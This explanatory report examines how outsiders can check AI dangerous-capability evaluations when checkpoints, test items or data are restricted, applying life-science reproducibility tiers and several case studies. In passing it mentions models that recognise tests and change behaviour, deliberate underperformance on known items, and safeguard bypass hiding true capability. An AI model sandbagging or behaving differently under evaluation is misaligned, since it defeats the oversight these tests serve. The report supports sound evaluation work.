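# Reproducibility of AI safety evaluations when models, prompts or data are restricted

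## What a safety evaluation is made of and why parts of it are withheld

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would enable serious harm, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. AI developers run these tests before they release a model, and outside firms and government institutes run some too. The results usually appear in a model card or system card, a document published with the model, and developers cite them as grounds for release. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) reports that twelve leading companies published or updated frameworks for severe risks in 2025, and that many of the safety claims in those frameworks are used to justify release decisions.

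Science normally guards against mistaken results through reproducibility, which means that other researchers can repeat the work and check whether the result holds. Machine learning in the life sciences has a reproducibility standard with bronze, silver and gold levels, but it assumes that authors can publish everything. Developers who test for dangerous capabilities often can't publish everything or prefer not to.

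Suppose a developer asks a new model 200 virology questions, and the model answers 58% of them correctly. The developer's threshold of concern, the score at which it would add safeguards, is 65%. The developer announces that the model falls below the threshold and releases it, but keeps the questions private. What would an outsider need in order to check this claim?

The announcement is a threshold claim, which says that a model is above or below a level of capability that calls for safeguards. Vishwarupe and colleagues would call "58% on these questions" a descriptive claim and "below the level of concern" a normative one, because the second supports a decision. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark of how models refuse risky biology requests, gives examples of such decisions. Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4.8 after its assessment, and OpenAI kept GPT-5.5 in its "High" category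 for biology and chemistry. Google DeepMind placed Gemini 3.1 Pro below its critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons but still deployed precautionary measures.

In the invented case 58% is 116 correct answers and 65% is 130. The whole claim hangs on 14 questions.

### The artifacts behind a score

An artifact is anything a person needs to run or check an evaluation. The virology test has nine: the checkpoint, its safeguard settings, the test items, the answer key, the grader, the harness, the elicitation method, the transcripts and the human baseline. Most of them could easily change 14 answers.

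A checkpoint is one saved version of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Developers keep adjusting a model before and after its release, so versions that share a product name can contain different information and refuse different requests. An outsider with the wrong checkpoint is therefore testing a different model from the one originally evaluated. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that six of 13 developers disclose no protocol for numbering and retiring versions.

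Safeguards are the trained refusals and filters that keep a model from answering dangerous questions. Suppose the model refused 30 of the 200 questions and the developer counted every refusal as a wrong answer. The model's 116 correct answers would give it a score of 58%, but it got 68% of the 170 questions it attempted right, and it might score above the threshold if a user found a way around the refusals. Counting refusals as wrong answers is a known fault in real reports. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) warn in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, that developers who test only the safeguarded model make it look less dangerous than it may be once someone bypasses the safeguards.

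The test items, each a question or task with the prompt that poses it, determine what a "virology" score measures. The same model would score differently on textbook questions than on questions about rescuing a failed experiment. Developers sometimes run only part of a longer test, and a subset of unusually hard items will lower the score, so McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to state how many items the original had and how they chose the subset. Format also matters, since a model that guesses among four options will get about a quarter of the questions right. McCaslin and colleagues note that OpenAI turned a published multiple-choice benchmark on laboratory protocols into open-ended questions for its o3 model, to make it harder and more realistic. That change is reasonable, but a reader who doesn't know about it will wrongly compare o3's score with scores on the multiple-choice version.

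The answer key lists the answers that count as correct, and in a specialised field it probably contains a few mistakes. The grader, a person or another AI model, decides whether a free-text answer matches the key. A strict grader and a lenient one could easily disagree about 14 answers in 200.

The harness is the software that presents items to a model, gives it tools and records its answers. Cutting off long answers or offering no web search lowers the same model's score. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biosecurity tasks for AI agents, recommends that tests give models a range of tools because models in ordinary use now have them. Elicitation is the effort to draw out a model's best performance through prompting, tools, extra attempts or further training. It matters most for a claim that a model is below a threshold, because weak elicitation produces a low score and a developer planning a release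 wants a low score.

Transcripts, the full record of prompts and answers, let a checker see what produced the score, including how many refusals there were, whether a tool failed, and whether the model showed signs of recognising the test. On that last point, Vishwarupe and colleagues cite the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which found that models now distinguish evaluation from deployment and change their behaviour accordingly.

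The last component is the human baseline, the score that people get on the same items. It is needed to interpret a model's score, as the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark of laboratory troubleshooting, shows. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, a 2025 announcement of the test, reports that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, about double the experts' average. Newer models have since overtaken o3. If the invented test were equally hard, a score of 58% would not be reassuring, and the developer would need to explain why it set the threshold at 65%.

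### Reproduction, replication and documents

Reproduction means getting the same result from the original artifacts. The outsider runs the same checkpoint on the same 200 items, with the same harness and grader, and checks whether about 116 answers are graded correct. This exposes mistakes in how the developer ran or reported the test, but not flaws in the test itself. If the answer key is wrong on 20 questions, the reproduction will repeat those errors.

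Replication means asking the same question with new artifacts, such as 200 new items from other virologists. If the model scored 72% on those, the claim that it is below the level of concern would look doubtful, even if the developer made no error in the original run.

In verification by documents, the checker reads the report, the logs and perhaps an attestation, without rerunning the evaluation. An attestation is a signed statement in which an independent party confirms that it has seen withheld material and reports what it found. A careful reader can catch a missing baseline or a threshold that was changed after the results came in, but not a false number that appears consistently in every document.

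Not all authors use these terms the same way. McCaslin and colleagues caution that even a very detailed report may not let others "replicate" every result, because the model version, the software around it or the test itself may be private. Under the definitions above, such restrictions mainly hinder reproduction.

A threshold claim needs more support than a reproduced score. In an example of good reporting from McCaslin and colleagues, a developer registers in advance that a score below 60% would be strong evidence against expert-level troubleshooting ability, while a score of 60% or more would be only some evidence for it and would call for further tests. This assumes that the test is easier than real laboratory work, so a model that fails the test would also fail in the laboratory. Whether the test is easier depends on its items, and an outsider could not find out by rerunning it.

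### Four reasons for withholding

Some evaluation material is withheld because it is dangerous in itself. An information hazard is a risk of harm from the spread of true information, and a detailed question about modifying a pathogen, printed with its correct answer, may well be one. *BioDisclose* (2026), a benchmark of biomedical safety under adversarial questioning, keeps its unredacted high-risk prompts and complete high-severity responses out of unrestricted public repositories, but allows their release to auditors and researchers under controlled access. Controlled access is sensible here because the danger depends on who reads the material and doesn't fade much with time. Test designers can also reduce the problem beforehand. One of the design principles of *ABC-Bench* is to measure dangerous capabilities while minimizing information hazards.

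Other items are harmless, but publishing them can make the test less reliable. Language models learn from text gathered from the web, so the next model may have studied the answers. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns that such contamination can inflate apparent capability. If the claim is that a model falls below a capability threshold, this inflation errs on the side of caution. But a developer that holds the items could, in principle, train a model to do badly on exactly those questions, which is a reason to keep a test from developers as well as from the public. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study of how far AI helps beginners with biology, participants agreed not to share the benchmark questions outside the study. (Hazard may also have been a reason, as one task concerned the construction of a novel biological agent.) Where leakage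 is the only worry, controlled access is stricter than necessary. The test's owner can publish a few samples, keep the rest private while the test is in use, and release everything once fresh items have replaced it.

Commercial secrecy covers training methods, model architecture and in-house elicitation techniques, among other things. Wan and colleagues found that only IBM and Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, disclosed how much computing power went into the final training run of their flagship models. They suggest that the others may regard computing infrastructure as a competitive advantage, though the companies have not admitted this. Commercial secrecy can also cover tests. According to *BioTIER*, most frontier firms now run proprietary biosecurity evaluations. Showing a reviewer material withheld for commercial reasons does not harm third parties, so a confidentiality agreement,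 or a law requiring developers to show the material to a regulator, would usually be enough to allow review.

The last reason is to protect the privacy of the people who took part. Human baselines come from virologists, some of whom won't want a published record of how they did or of their skill at weapons-related questions. The organisers of the novice-uplift study also took a small precaution by telling participants to leave personally identifiable information out of their notes. Removing names, reporting results by group and asking for consent will generally solve this, because an outsider needs to know that a dozen virologists with doctorates averaged a certain score, but not who they were.

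The reasons overlap in practice. The 200 virology questions might be both hazardous and liable to leak, and retiring them after a year would address only the leak. Transcripts could fall under all four reasons. Outsiders need to know the developer's reason for each omission to decide what to request. They can ask for a vetted reader to see the material if the reason is hazard, or for a confidentiality agreement if it is trade secrecy. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe Anthropic's April 2026 release of Claude Mythos Preview as one of the most cooperative disclosures they know of, with a public technical report and independent evaluations, but key sections of the risk report were still redacted.

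### How much developers disclose now

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on 100 indicators of what they make public about their main models. Wan and colleagues report an average of 40.69 for the 13 companies in the 2025 edition, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), published that October, still reports the 2025 edition and advises care in interpreting the fall. The advice is sound because 55 of the 100 indicators were new in 2025, only nine stayed the same, and the Index team made several of the criteria stricter. Some of the drop may therefore come from changes to the indicators and criteria. But companies have also become less willing to take part. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) records that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit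 reports, against 74% the year before.

Twelve of the 13 companies published evaluations of their models' capabilities, and two (AI21 Labs and IBM) released the code and prompts that outsiders need to reproduce the results. Only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and reported the results at release. Of those, only IBM made its risk evaluation reproducible. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies report capabilities more than risks because good capability results help sell a model, while published risks could invite lawsuits.

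Four out of 13 probably understates how much testing goes on. The Index counts only results published with the model, while SecureBio's *2025 in Review* says that model cards or risk frameworks from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have cited its tests. The Index also describes flagship models as of May 2025, several generations ago. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), a summary of Stanford's annual AI Index, reports that the most common form of release in 2025 was an API, which lets outsiders send questions to a model without holding its checkpoint.

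Since 2025, the Transparency Index has counted an evaluation as reproducible only if its code and prompts are public. The invented virology test could never qualify, and neither could any other test with hazardous prompts. A developer that can't safely publish its questions gets the same zero as one that prefers to keep them private, so the score doesn't show why the questions were withheld.

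## The bronze, silver and gold standards of life-science machine learning

The Transparency Index rates an evaluation yes or no. Six researchers proposed the bronze, silver and gold standards in 2021, and they preferred a sliding scale based on how long a stranger would need to repeat the work. That time is infinite when something essential is missing and close to zero when a single keystroke repeats the whole analysis. The three standards are points on this scale.

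The proposal is for biologists who train a model on data such as gene activity or microscope images and then publish its predictions. The artifacts of such a study are its data, trained model and code. In the virology test, the data would be the 200 questions and the answer key, the model would be the checkpoint, and the code would be the harness and the grading program.

### Bronze: publish the data, the model and the code

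To reach bronze, authors must make all three public. Without them, the researchers argue, nobody can reproduce the work at all.

The data must be available in raw form by the time the paper or preprint appears, mainly because authors can report only the biases they know about. If most of the cancer images in a dataset came from one hospital's scanner, a model trained on them may learn to recognise the scanner, and a reader who has only the paper is unlikely to notice.

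The code must include every step from preparing the data to drawing the figures. A written methods section leaves out small decisions, and a stranger who guesses them differently will get a different result. *Model Integration in Computational Biology*, a review, describes an attempt by the BioModels group to rebuild 455 published kinetic models, which are sets of equations for the speed of biological processes. The group couldn't reproduce 49% of them from the information in the papers. With extra work, and sometimes the authors' help, it then reproduced another 12% of the total.

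Authors must also publish the trained weights. Retraining the model from the same data and code takes time and computing power and, more importantly, may produce different weights. Training usually starts from random numbers and shuffles the data, and some of the arithmetic on graphics processors (GPUs) varies slightly from run to run. With the published weights, readers can examine the model that produced the result, for instance to see whether it works equally well for men and women.

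All of this belongs in an archive such as Zenodo, which keeps a permanent copy. A page on the code-sharing site GitHub is not enough by itself, because the page's owner can change or delete it. Authors don't have to publish every model they trained while trying out settings, as long as others can reproduce the results without them.

### Silver and gold: make the rerun quick

Someone who has everything bronze requires can still spend days trying to run the code, because most analyses rely on other people's software packages, and code that ran with last year's versions may crash with this year's. Silver therefore requires that one command install all the necessary software in the right versions. Authors can do this with a container, a file that packages the software environment along with the code. The researchers warn that code is hard to build on if it runs only inside its container, so they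 recommend that it also work on the latest version of at least one operating system.

Silver also requires authors to record the order of the steps, the operating system, the processors and memory they used, and how long the analysis took. Recording these details takes little effort, but without them, anyone repeating the analysis would have to work them out by trial and error. Finally, authors must make the random parts of the analysis come out the same on every run, mainly by fixing the seeds, the starting values from which a program generates its random choices. This doesn't always work on GPUs, which is one more reason to publish the weights.

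The gold standard requires a single command to run the entire analysis, from downloading the data to producing the tables and figures. Workflow programs such as Snakemake make this easier because they run the steps in order and can resume after an error. If the virology test met the gold standard, anyone could use one command to run the harness, which would ask the checkpoint 200 questions, grade the answers and print the score of 58%.

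The researchers preferred these requirements to more detailed reporting, which they compared to the nutrition label on a packet of food.

### Two exceptions

Some biologists work with patient records that they can't publish. The standard allows them to put the data in a repository open only to approved people, if the journal explicitly agrees. Without that condition, the researchers who proposed the standard feared that controlled access would become another version of "data available upon request", a promise that often doesn't lead to access. When the BioModels group contacted corresponding authors about their models, fewer than 30% responded.

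Authors who can't share their data must still share the model. If both are missing, the code is nearly useless. If the model is public, others can try it on different data, though they can't fully reproduce the study. However, attackers can sometimes extract private training records from a published model's weights. The researchers therefore recommend training methods such as differential privacy, which adds noise so that no single patient's record has much influence on the model. This protects patients, but it would do nothing about a model with dangerous abilities. And if the virology developer keeps both its weights and its questions private, publishing the harness would help an outsider very little.

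The other exception is for analyses that take so much computing that hardly anyone could repeat them. For these, the researchers ask for intermediate outputs, the saved results of earlier steps, so that others can check the later ones. In the virology test, these would be the model's 200 answers. An outsider with the answer key could regrade them and see whether 116 are correct without running the model, but would have to trust that the answers came from the right checkpoint.

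### The leukaemia knowledge bank

Xu and Mansmann (2022), in *Validating the knowledge bank approach for personalized prediction of survival*, based a 19-item checklist on the 2021 standard and several other guidelines. They applied it to the "knowledge bank", a tool for acute myeloid leukaemia, a fast-growing blood cancer. Gerstung and colleagues had built the tool from the records of 1,540 patients in three clinical trials. It predicts survival from 105 clinical and genetic factors and is meant to help doctors decide whether to give a patient a stem-cell transplant during the first remission or only after a relapse.

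Gerstung and colleagues had made their anonymised data, their code and a 135-page technical note public, which is far more than most authors share. Xu and Mansmann nevertheless rated the study only "partially reproducible". They regenerated five of its figures or figure panels, in whole or in part, but failed to regenerate nine others, including the main prediction results.

One data file was missing. It came from a public cancer database, but Xu and Mansmann couldn't tell how the original team had extracted and processed it. The instructions for building the container required an old version of R, the programming language of the analysis, to be already installed, and the underlying operating system had become too old for essential packages. Eighteen sections of the analysis used parallel code written for the original team's computer cluster, and Xu and Mansmann couldn't adapt most of it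 to their own machines. Coding errors also stopped the run.

Where the code did run, the results were close. The original team had predicted that 63.68% of patients would survive three years if each received the best treatment for them, and the rerun gave 62.41%. But Xu and Mansmann's results varied slightly between reruns, even with a fixed seed, and they suspect a hidden problem with the random numbers.

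Most of these problems are ones that the tiers address. The missing file keeps the study below bronze, and the container and the random numbers are matters for silver. (The knowledge bank is older than the standard, so its authors can hardly be blamed for missing it.)

Xu and Mansmann made their most important discovery by reading the code. Even for predictions made at diagnosis, the model used facts that nobody knows at that point, such as the length of the first remission. They also objected that the original study used a model built only to predict survival to compare treatments, which could lead readers to conclude that an early transplant causes the better outcome. When they rebuilt the model with only the 995 patients who were eligible for an early transplant, the estimated benefit disappeared for patients whose predicted three-year mortality on standard chemotherapy was below 40%.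 A gold-standard rerun would have reproduced the original, flawed estimate. The open code was valuable here because it let two specialists read and question the method.

### Does sharing raise the rate of successful reproduction?

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024) selected ten of the most cited empirical AI papers from each of the years 2012, 2014 and 2016. They excluded eight of the 30 because they couldn't access the data or hardware, and spent up to 40 hours trying to reproduce each of the other 22. They at least partly reproduced six of the seven papers with public code and data (86%) and five of the 15 with only public data (33%).

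The gap is large, but a paper counted as at least partly reproduced even if only one of its experiments agreed with the original. For one of the six successes, the team completed only one experiment out of ten. The sample is also small. If sharing code made no difference, a gap at least this wide would occur by chance about 6% of the time (two-sided Fisher's exact test). Authors who share their code may also be more careful in general.

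Gundersen and colleagues also recorded what went wrong. In some papers the dataset online differed from the one described, and in others the authors hadn't explained how they divided the data for training and testing. The team couldn't reproduce any paper with either problem, but they reproduced all four papers that didn't specify their random seeds. I would be wary of their conclusion that poor documentation of code matters little as long as the code is shared, which would make silver look much less important than bronze.

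 A flaw in the code usually shows only when the code is public, and the papers with public code nearly all succeeded anyway.

AI agents have since made larger samples practical. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) had four agents try to reproduce the central result of each of 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. The best agent reproduced 14 of 34 papers (41%) when the code, data and weights had been released. The best result was 9 of 33 (27%) when the weights were missing and the agent had to train the model itself, and 5 of 33 (15%) when the code was missing. These rates are low partly because the study left out Claude, GPT and Gemini due to their cost.

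For the strongest agent, the difference between full release and missing code is too large to attribute to chance, but the difference between full release and missing weights is not. The experiment therefore supports publishing code more strongly than publishing weights. This matters less for a safety evaluation than it might seem, because an agent in this experiment succeeded if a newly trained model came close enough to the published number, whereas the developer's 58% applies to one particular checkpoint.

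Neither study tests what silver and gold add once the code is public. *ReproBridge* (Wang, Meng et al., 2026) comes close. It gave four AI models the same 1,029 results to reproduce, from 36 papers, under two conditions. The models worked either from the original code release or from a package with repaired code, a setup for the software environment, a launcher for each experiment and a written guide. Average success was 76.4% with the original release and 92.6% with the package. Differences in how careful the authors were can't explain this gap, because both conditions used the same papers.

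The package helped the weaker models most. Gemini 3.8 Flash gained 23.2 percentage points and Opus 5 gained 5.5, presumably because Opus 5 could already fill in many of the missing details. In a smaller test with one model, removing any single part of the package lowered success by 3.1 to 5.2 points. Wang and colleagues also timed a model on 45 tasks from another benchmark, and the median session fell from 33 minutes to 14. The 2021 scale is supposed to measure time, so this result supports it fairly directly.

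Some of the gain came from fixing bugs, which neither the silver nor the gold standard requires. One paper's released code gave all 10,000 validation images the same label. The test also covered only results that human reproducers had already matched, about 70% of those the team had selected. It therefore shows how much good packaging helps when the essential artifacts are public, but not whether packaging can make up for missing ones.

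### How many papers would qualify

Ahmed, Kommineni and colleagues (2025) discuss the three tiers in *Evaluating the method reproducibility of deep learning models in biodiversity research* and propose a five-level scale. Of the 100 papers they examined, 50 provided a dataset and 30 provided code, so at most 30 could have reached bronze. Their lowest level is easier to meet than bronze in one respect, since it requires a description of the model's architecture rather than the trained weights.

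Sharing is more common at the big AI conferences. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, used a language model to classify 56,800 papers from five of them. The share of empirical papers with both open code and open data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024. Coakley and colleagues estimate that the share of reproducible papers rose from 28% to 64% over the same period, but their estimate applies the 86% and 33% from Gundersen and colleagues to every year and conference. The 86% comes from seven papers, and its 95% confidence interval is about 49% to 97%.

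They also counted code as open if the paper mentioned a link to it, without checking whether the code worked. *Functional R code is rare in species distribution and abundance papers* reports that 28% of the ecology papers in its sample shared enough to be potentially reproducible, and that the code ran for only 27% of the papers that shared both data and code.

Conferences have tried to improve reproducibility with checklists for authors. Coakley and colleagues found no evidence that documentation improved faster after the checklists were introduced. The *Biometrical Journal* uses a stricter method and has someone run the code before publication. Xu, who worked there as a reproducibility editor, estimates that about two in ten submissions work from the start. The rest usually need three or four rounds of corrections between authors and editors.

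## Which checks remain when the model, the prompts or the data are withheld

An outsider who wants to check the virology developer's 58% has neither the questions nor the model, whereas a reproducibility editor at the *Biometrical Journal* has a paper's code and data. Some checks are still possible, and which ones depends on what is missing.

### What counts as the model and the data

In a life-science study, researchers train a model on their data, so the model is one of the study's results. If they don't publish it, others can train it again from the data and code, although the new weights may differ. A safety evaluation instead measures a model that the developer has already trained at great expense, and outsiders who can't run the tested checkpoint have no way to train their own version.

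The data of a safety evaluation are the test items, the answer key, the transcripts and the human results. A developer can publish or withhold each of these separately. For example, the virology developer could publish its human experts' average score and the model's score on each question while keeping the questions private.

Code is the easiest part of an evaluation to share. A harness that sends out questions and stores the answers usually contains nothing dangerous, so the developer can publish it, perhaps without a few secret elicitation prompts. But the grader may be another AI model, and if that model is available only through a company's API, the company can change or withdraw it. The developer should therefore record the grader's version and keep its grades.

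The silver and gold requirements need small changes. Outsiders usually can't fix the random seed of a model that runs on someone else's servers, so recording the settings, the number of attempts per question and every answer is more useful. A single command can repeat the whole test even when the questions are hazardous, as long as whoever runs it has permission to hold them.

The artifacts an outsider needs also depend on the claim. Vishwarupe and colleagues list them for five types of claim. To check that a model refuses 94% of harmful prompts, a reader needs the prompts, the judging protocol, the scoring rubric and the model version. To check a red team's finding that a model gives no dangerous help above some threshold, the reader needs the protocol, the scope of the test set, and the threshold with the reasons for it. Vishwarupe and colleagues say developers almost never publish the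 protocol or the reasons. The danger of releasing test content hardly justifies withholding the reasons, since the virology developer could explain why it chose 65% without revealing any questions.

### Eight combinations

In the table below, an open model is one whose weights anyone can download, and a closed model is one that outsiders can't run at all. The table leaves out models that outsiders can use only through an interface, which fall in between. Items are open if the questions and the answer key are public. Results are open if the transcripts and the score on each item are public. If the items are closed, the developer has to cut the questions and any dangerous answers out of the transcripts before publishing them. The harness is public in every case.

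| Model | Items | Results | Checks that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Open | Open | Full rerun, compared answer by answer; replication on fresh items; rescoring of the stored transcripts; arithmetic on item scores |
| Open | Open | Closed | Full rerun, compared only with the published total; replication on fresh items |
| Open | Closed | Open | Rerun by whoever holds the items; replication on fresh items; arithmetic on item scores; partial rescoring |
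| Open | Closed | Closed | Rerun by whoever holds the items; replication on fresh items |
| Closed | Open | Open | Rescoring of the stored transcripts; arithmetic on item scores |
| Closed | Open | Closed | Documents only, though experts can inspect the questions and the key |
| Closed | Closed | Open | Arithmetic on item scores; rescoring of whatever answers survive the cuts |
| Closed | Closed | Closed | Documents only |

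Outsiders can replicate the result on new questions in every row where the model is open, but in none where it is closed. Rerunning the original 200 questions repeats any flaws in them, so an outsider who could have either the questions or the model would usually learn more from the model. Other virologists can write new questions, although in this field those may be hazardous too.

A rerun by whoever holds the test items is a valuable check if the holder is independent of the developer. SecureBio, for instance, writes biology tests that several developers use, and it could run its own questions on any open model. In the invented case the developer holds the items, so with a rerun it would only be checking itself.

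Published test questions and answers are useful even when the model is withheld. Experts can check the answer key for mistakes, and anyone can give the questions to other models. If an old model that nobody considers dangerous scored 60%, a danger threshold of 65% would need a better explanation.

Rescoring can change a conclusion when the score is close to the threshold. In a hypothetical submission by Vishwarupe and colleagues, the AI grader disagrees with most human graders on about 8% of 200 sampled prompts. In the virology test, 8% would be 16 answers, and the model is only 14 correct answers short of the 65% threshold. If the grader had marked nearly all of those 16 wrong when they were correct, rescoring would bring the model up to the threshold.

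Checking the arithmetic on item scores takes little effort. It shows whether the scores add up to 116 and whether the developer left any questions out of the total, but not whether any individual score is right.

### Redacted logs as intermediate outputs

An evaluation with a public harness but a closed model and closed items doesn't reach even bronze, because it meets only one of the three requirements for that level. The exception for patient records doesn't help, because it still requires a public model.

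The exception for very expensive analyses is more promising, because a redacted log can serve as the intermediate outputs it requires. For each of the 200 questions, the virology developer could publish an item number, a broad topic, the checkpoint's identifier, the number of attempts, the grader's verdict, and whether the model refused or a tool failed, none of which would help anyone modify a virus.

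If a developer withheld the test questions but released a log of the result for each one, an outsider could count the correct answers and see whether the developer marked refusals as wrong. The outsider could also see whether the wrong answers cluster in one topic, which may matter more than the total. For a multiple-choice test, the log could include the letter the model chose and the correct letter, since these reveal little about the question.

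The outsider would still have to trust that the verdicts are right and that the answers came from the stated checkpoint. Confidential reviewers could check more. In the sample submission, Vishwarupe and colleagues give them all the prompts and their origins, the grader's instructions, the score on every prompt, and access to the checkpoint and its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. The redacted log is roughly what is left of this package after the developer removes everything dangerous or secret.

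### Four grades of access to the model

Most leading models can't be downloaded, but evaluators can still get some access to them. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) classifies access by how much of the model's inner workings an evaluator can see. Black-box access means sending queries and reading the outputs. Grey-box access adds limited information about the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to each word, or permission to train the model further. White-box access gives full access to the internals.

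Whether the safeguards are on matters at least as much for a rerun. A more useful scale for reruns has four levels of access: the weights, a privileged interface with the safeguards off, the public interface, and no access.

An outsider who has the weights can ask the model the 200 questions as often as necessary and train the model to stop refusing. Because the developer can't alter or retire the outsider's copy, this is the only grade of access at which a rerun doesn't depend on the developer's continued cooperation.

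With a privileged interface, the model stays on the developer's servers, but approved testers can use it without the usual safeguards. They can rerun the virology test if the developer keeps the same checkpoint available. "Safeguards off" is ambiguous because a developer may switch off the separate classifiers that screen questions and answers, while the model itself is still trained to refuse. Removing those refusals takes a different checkpoint. Vishwarupe and colleagues therefore want authors to state which system they tested, such as a "refusal-relaxed" checkpoint, a representative launch checkpoint or the production configuration. A tester who receives the production configuration can't reproduce a score from the refusal-relaxed checkpoint except by luck.

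The problem is worse with the public interface. Suppose the virology developer got its 58% with the safeguards off, and an outsider who has obtained the questions sends them through the public interface. The filters block 60 of them. If the model would have answered 58% of the blocked questions correctly, the outsider will count about 81 correct answers, or 41% of all the questions. This result neither supports nor contradicts the developer's, because it measures the model and the filters together. *Expanding External Access* warns that such filters can hide the most a model can do, and that query limits may leave testers with too few answers for a statistically significant result.

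*Expanding External Access* points out that testers can use a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, to tell a refusal or apparent underperformance from a real lack of ability. A developer could give testers access to this reasoning without handing over the weights.

Outsiders can still use the public interface to refute some claims that a model scores below a threshold, but they can't use it to confirm them. Suppose the claim is that a model scores below 65%. If outsiders write equally hard questions and the model answers 72% of them correctly with its safeguards on, it can evidently do at least that well, which casts doubt on the claim. A score of 41% would prove little, since the filters might have lowered it.

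Outsiders without access have only the documents and results the developer has published. Unless the developer gives them access earlier, they are in this position until the release, so they can't check the claim before the developer acts on it.

### Who can repeat the work, and how easily

The bronze, silver and gold tiers describe how easily someone can repeat the work, assuming that anyone may try. Vishwarupe and colleagues classify safety claims by who may examine the evidence: the public, approved reviewers, or no outsiders. Combining the two gives a scale with two axes, ease of repetition and access to the evidence. This combined scale was devised for this report and is not a published standard.

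This scale rates an evaluation by the tier each group of people could reach. A group reaches bronze if it can obtain the items, the key and the harness, and can run the tested checkpoint with the tested safeguard settings. The original standard requires the weights, but here an interface to that exact checkpoint is enough, because a rerun needs only the model's answers. Silver and gold require the same packaging and automation as in the original standard.

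The table below shows where the virology test falls on this scale, assuming the developer has automated the test for its own use. A company that tests many checkpoints has good reason to do so.

| State of the virology test | Public | Approved people | Nobody outside (developer only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As announced | Below bronze | Below bronze | Gold |
| A government institute gets the questions, key and harness, but only the public interface | Below bronze | Below bronze | Gold |
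| The institute also gets the tested checkpoint with the safeguards off | Below bronze | Bronze | Gold |
| The developer also documents the settings and packages the software | Below bronze | Silver | Gold |

As announced, the test rates gold for the developer and below bronze for everyone else. The developer could truthfully call it "fully reproducible", but that claim would be worthless to an outsider.

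Giving more people access to hazardous questions may create a security risk, but better packaging mostly takes engineers' time, so the hazard doesn't justify poor records. If anything, good packaging matters more when access is restricted, because few people can do the checking and they shouldn't have to spend their time installing software.

### A trial of AI help for laboratory novices

Results from human participants are especially hard to repeat, because people can't be returned to the state they were in before the study. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Between June and August 2025, they had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The tasks used harmless materials to model reverse genetics,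 the construction of a virus from its genetic sequence. One group of 76 could use the internet with AI tools blocked, and the other 77 could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

The main measure was success in all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 participants with AI succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), so the trial found no significant benefit. The AI group did better in four of the five individual tasks. The biggest gap, in growing cells (68.8% with AI and 55.3% without), was just short of statistical significance.

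Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% and 19%. The trial had so few successes that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The team's own summary, Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, points out that one or two lucky participants can change the result. Two more successes in the AI group would have raised its success rate to 7.8% and reversed the order of the two groups.

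#### What the team released

Hong and colleagues list a preregistration appendix, a statistical analysis plan and the analysis code, with instructions and a specification of the software environment. They also published the program that assigned participants to groups. It uses random numbers from a public source, drawn at times the team registered in advance, so someone with the participant list could confirm that nobody manipulated the assignment. The paper describes the tasks and the success criteria.

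The paper's data and code statements don't list participant-level data or chat logs. Privacy is a plausible reason, because the participants came from one metropolitan area and the summary tables already contain categories with a single person. Without the data, the statistical analysis stays below bronze despite the careful packaging. It would be close to silver for everyone if the data were public too.

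#### What outsiders can still check

Anyone can redo the main comparison from just the counts, 4 of 77 with AI and 5 of 76 without. The counts for the individual tasks are easy to recover from the percentages. In virus production, for example, Active Site reports 18% with AI and 12% without, which must be 14 of 77 and 9 of 76. These counts are also enough to refit the simpler of the statistical models Hong and colleagues used to combine the tasks.

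Using their preferred model, which accounts for each participant's skill, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. To rerun that model, an outsider has to know which participants passed which tasks. A file with 153 rows, each giving a participant's group and five pass-or-fail results, should be enough. Such a file would reveal very little about anyone if it left out age, ethnicity and education.

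The documents also show that, after the trial but before the analysts learned who had used AI, the team cut the amount of virus required for success to a fifth of the original figure. Hong and colleagues explain that participants had received only small volumes of the necessary DNA. The explanation is reasonable, but without each participant's measurements, an outsider can't find out whether the original requirement would have changed the result.

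A careful reading can resolve some apparent contradictions between sources. Active Site reports that the AI group was ahead at 16 of 17 steps, while the paper reports 21 of 22. Active Site seems to have counted only the three core tasks, which have 17 steps in the paper's list. The paper's total also includes five steps from a further task, measuring RNA.

The chat logs have already been useful to people with access. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and Sanders, describes how SecureBio and RAND, a policy research organisation, analysed the participants' transcripts. They found that the models often gave incorrect advice, so a lack of hands-on skill was probably not the only thing that held the novices back. Nobody could have tested this explanation with the success rates alone. They also found that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice.

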